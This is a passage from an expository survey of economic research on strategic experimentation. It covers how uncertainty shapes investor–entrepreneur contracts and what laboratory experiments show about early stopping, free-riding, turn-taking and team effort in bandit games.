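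Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty has the opposite effect. As failures accumulate, the entrepreneur comes to think the problem is hard and loses interest in new approaches. The investor, who doesn't pay for them, still wants them tried, and may raise the entrepreneur's share to keep the search going. The prospect of a higher share later gives the entrepreneur less reason to hurry now, so the investor also has to offer a higher share in the meantime.

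The best share can therefore fall, rise and fall again. Wu gives an example in which a good approach succeeds at rate 3 if the problem is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, and the problem is initially hard with probability 5%. At first the investor treats the problem as easy and lowers the entrepreneur's share. The investor raises it when failures make them both doubt that the problem is easy, and lowers it again once they are nearly sure it is hard. For a while, an entrepreneur who succeeds later gets a larger share than one who succeeds sooner. This resembles Manso's tolerance for failure, but it comes from the investor's growing need to counter pessimism.

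Wu considers only contracts under which the entrepreneur keeps adding new approaches gradually. That rules out deadlines, so it remains open whether an investor could do better by setting one.

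## What people do in laboratory experiments

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play the games. People working alone tend to give up earlier than the theory predicts. People who can learn from one another do free-ride, but not always when or how the equilibria predict.

### Recreating discounting and continuous time

An experiment lasts an hour or two, so participants have little reason to discount its payoffs. Experimenters reproduce the effect of discounting by ending each game at a random time. If the game ends with a constant probability r per second, it is still running after t seconds with probability exp(-rt), which is the weight that a player with discount rate r gives to a payoff t seconds away. A participant who wants the highest average earnings should therefore act like the discounting player in the theory. A fixed end time would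 make exploring less worthwhile as the end approached, as Hudja and Woods (2024) point out in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*.

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, approximate continuous time by updating the screens every second and letting participants switch whenever they like. The safe alternative pays 10 per second. A good approach pays 2,500 with probability 1/100 each second, an average of 25 per second, and a bad one pays nothing. The approach is good with probability 1/2, and games last two minutes on average. A lone player's belief that the approach is good falls to the myopic cut-off of 0.4 after 41 seconds of trying it without success, and to the single-player cut-off of 0.233 after 119 seconds.

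### People on their own tend to stop early

Hudja and Woods (2024) provide the most direct test of the one-player model in *Exploration versus exploitation*. They varied the initial belief, the safe payoff and the discount factor, and participants responded to all three in the predicted direction. But participants responded too little to the initial belief and the safe payoff, and they typically explored less than predicted. These treatments do not test whether people respond correctly to the breakthrough rate λ.

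An older experiment by Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) found no effect of the discount rate or of the value of information. Hudja and Woods put little weight on this result in their survey because the experiment's design made it hard to identify when a participant was ready to give up.

Hoelzemann and Klein's control groups provide another check. Their members could see one another's screens, but each had an independent approach, so a partner's results were no help. In about 80% of cases, participants followed a cut-off strategy, and they spent 82% to 84% of their time on the uncertain approach, almost exactly as predicted. That average hides errors in both directions. At beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, where they should have worked all the time, they did so 78% of the time. Below the cut-off, where they should have stopped, they still worked 65% to 76% of the time in the few games that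 lasted long enough. (Only persistent participants reached those beliefs, so these last figures overstate how long people persist in general.)

Participants had little to gain from finding the exact cut-off. In this game, quitting after 80 seconds instead of 119 lowers expected earnings by about 1.3%, or 20 Australian cents.

### What could explain early stopping

There is only weak evidence that risk aversion, the obvious explanation, causes people to stop early. Hudja's dissertation, *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, includes an earlier version of the one-player test and estimates that risk aversion contributed. The published paper concludes that neither risk aversion nor the random ending causes the early stopping, and suggests that people have mistaken beliefs about exploration. It is also unclear whether risk-averse people should stop early. *A note on optimal experimentation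 under risk aversion* shows that a more risk-averse player may be more willing to try the uncertain approach, because what the player learns reduces later risk.

Ordinary impatience can't matter much in a two-minute game, but a participant who expected the game to end sooner than it does would behave like an impatient player. In Hoelzemann and Klein's game, someone who thought games lasted one minute on average would quit after 88 seconds. Hudja and Woods's finding on the random ending counts against this explanation.

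People often react too little to evidence, and underreacting to failures would make them stop exploring too late. They could stop too early if they overestimated how quickly a good approach succeeds. People may also undervalue information, but Hoelzemann and Klein cite experiments by Anderson (2001, 2012) in which participants explored too little even though they would pay more than predicted for perfect information. Perhaps people want the information but don't realize they can get it by exploring.

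### Groups that share an approach

Hoelzemann and Klein mainly studied how behavior changes when players can learn from one another. They assigned 100 participants in Sydney to groups of two or three, and each group played six games. In half of the groups, the approach was either good for every player or bad for every player, and the other half served as controls. Both halves faced the same random draws for the length of the games and the timing of successes, so luck in those draws can't explain the differences between them.

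The comparison tests two predictions. In the best equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues found, members of a sharing group use the same cut-off that people in the control groups should use. In the Markov equilibria of Keller and colleagues, group members take turns experimenting. Participants could choose only full effort or none, which rules out the symmetric equilibrium.

| | Pairs, shared approach | Pairs, control | Threes, shared approach | Threes, control |
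|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the uncertain approach | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Cases in which a participant followed a cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player at work | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

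The first row doesn't prove that people free-ride, because beliefs fall faster when several players fail on the same approach, which would reduce effort even without free-riding. The second row compares players at similar beliefs, and members of sharing groups still worked much less. They also earned more, although for pairs this difference is only marginally significant. Eye-tracking supports the explanation that they were learning from each other. Members of sharing pairs directed 39% of their gazes at their partner's results, compared with 14% in control pairs.

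The simple cut-off prediction fails most clearly. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling, since the best equilibrium is easy to follow and people in the control groups mostly did use cut-offs. They conclude, though not firmly, that the frequent switches and long stretches with a single player at work look more like the turn-taking of the Markov equilibria, especially in pairs. Their caution seems right, because people who each hope that somebody else will do the work, and step in when nobody does, could produce a similar pattern without coordinating on any equilibrium. For pairs, the best equilibrium also paid only about ten Australian cents more per game than the Markov equilibria, so participants had almost no financial reason to prefer it.

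Participants also started free-riding too early. At beliefs where a player should work whatever the others do, members of sharing groups worked 63% to 68% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% in the control groups. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants meant to hold back only at lower beliefs but misjudged when their beliefs had fallen that far. The results for pairs fit this explanation, because the gap between sharing and control groups widened as beliefs fell, but in groups of three the gap did not widen.

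Sharing groups also continued below the single-player cut-off, where the model predicts they will stop. They spent 51% of their time there on the uncertain approach in pairs and 33% in threes. The control groups persisted even more, so Hoelzemann and Klein find no sign of encouragement, which this model does not predict. Continuing somewhat below the single-player cut-off benefits the group as a whole. The paper lists joint cut-offs of 0.103 for pairs and 0.054 for threes, but its formula gives 0.164 and 0.127; the comparisons above don't use these numbers. Kwon (2020), in *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit*, also found that groups kept going at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted, and so produced more information than individuals.

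### Who goes first when one player has less to lose

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) give two players different safe payoffs, so that they don't have to work out who should take the risk, as identical players would. In each of two periods, a player takes either the safe payoff or three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, where each red ball pays $5. Both players see all the draws. The three draws together are worth $7.50 on average, so a player with a safe payoff of $8 should choose them in the first period only for the information, and only if the partner won't.

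The next table shows what the 52 participants did in the first period over twenty rounds. The last column, calculated from the design, shows how much a player loses on average by choosing wrongly when the partner plays the equilibrium.

| Own safe payoff | Partner's safe payoff | Should take the draws | Took the draws | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Yes | 95% | $3.75 |
| $8 | $4 | No | 22% | $0.36 |
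| $8 | $12 | Yes | 47% | $0.75 |
| $12 | $8 | No | 2% | $4.34 |

Players with an $8 safe payoff took the draws more than twice as often when their partner was unlikely to draw, so they took account of what the partner would do. Yet more than half of them refused when they should have gone first, although this mistake costs twice as much as drawing unnecessarily. A player who looked only at the current period would make this mistake. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also reports a bias towards too little experimentation and a significant strategic effect.

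### Teams that work harder than predicted

Players may behave differently when a breakthrough pays everyone. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) tested a two-stage version of Bonatti and Hörner's model with 384 students in Amsterdam. Two partners each choose an effort between 0% and 100%, and a breakthrough pays both of them €13. A project is good with probability 1/2. If a joint project is good, the chance of success in each stage equals the partners' average effort. Effort e costs a partner 2e² euros, where e = 1 is full effort. The partners had separate projects in half of the sessions, and they could see each other's first-stage effort in half of the sessions.

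| Project | Partner's effort | First stage: predicted | First stage: actual | Second stage: predicted | Second stage: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Joint | Hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Separate | Visible | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate | Hidden | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |

Theory predicts that partners on a joint project will hold back at first if they can see each other's effort, to avoid discouraging each other. In the laboratory, partners instead worked about 15% harder when effort was visible than when it was hidden, though the difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058).

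Participants understood that visible effort could be discouraging. When Brütt asked for their beliefs after the first stage, they were more pessimistic the harder they had seen their partner work, and they expected their partner to react the same way. Short-sightedness explains part of the high effort, since a player who ignored the second stage would choose 81%, but it can't explain why making effort visible raised it. Brütt's explanation is that people lead by example and create a norm of working hard. This explanation fits the data best, but the experiment did not vary norms directly, so it still needs its own test.

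Participants also updated too little. With a joint project and visible effort, their average belief that the project could work was 29% after failure, while Bayes' rule gives 21%. A player with a belief of 29% should put 47% effort into the second stage, but participants put in 27%. Undervaluing information can't explain this low effort, because the second stage is the last and nothing learned in it can be used.

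### Contests and votes

In Hudja's experiment on innovation contests, groups of four rivals made more attempts in total and innovated more often than groups of two, although the equilibrium chance of innovation was the same for both. Participants seemed to give their own failures more weight than their rivals'. That would keep large groups optimistic for too long and offset some of the loss from free-riding. Brütt's participants didn't show this bias, since they lowered their beliefs more in response to a partner's visible effort than to their own.

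Hudja also tested a model by Strulovici (2010) in which a group votes on whether to keep a reform that may benefit some members and not others. As predicted, groups gave up sooner than single decision-makers did. Both gave up sooner than they should have, and further treatments suggested that this was probably not due to risk aversion or mistakes in updating beliefs.

According to Hudja and Woods's survey, an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017) found that contests did better when successes were kept secret than when they were announced.

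### Several uncertain approaches

Experiments with several unknown options are common, but they use a different model. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) alone covers 801 participants and 109,800 choices. In another 2022 experiment, by Hudja and Woods, each of two options paid off at its own unknown rate, and the game had a 4% chance of ending after every choice. Most commonly, participants learned from past rewards while leaning towards the option they had chosen last.

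People tend to explore too much when every option is uncertain, but they explore too little when they have one uncertain approach and a safe alternative. Hudja and Woods's survey gives two possible reasons. People may value exploration differently in different settings, or they may always undervalue it but choose somewhat at random, which looks like exploration when every option is uncertain. Until researchers know which explanation is right, results from experiments with one uncertain approach are a poor guide to how people would divide effort among several.

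The survey describes no experiment on how people divide effort among approaches that follow the breakthrough model, and none in which the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Hoelzemann and Klein also call for tests of encouragement when breakthroughs are inconclusive, and of games in which players can't see each other's results.

A test of the highest-hazard rule would have to track how participants divide their effort, because it is hard to infer this from their earnings. In the earlier example with two independent approaches, an equal split does almost as well over four years as the best plan. The approaches would also need different breakthrough rates, because if the rates are equal, a participant who works on whichever approach seems most likely to be good is also following the rule.
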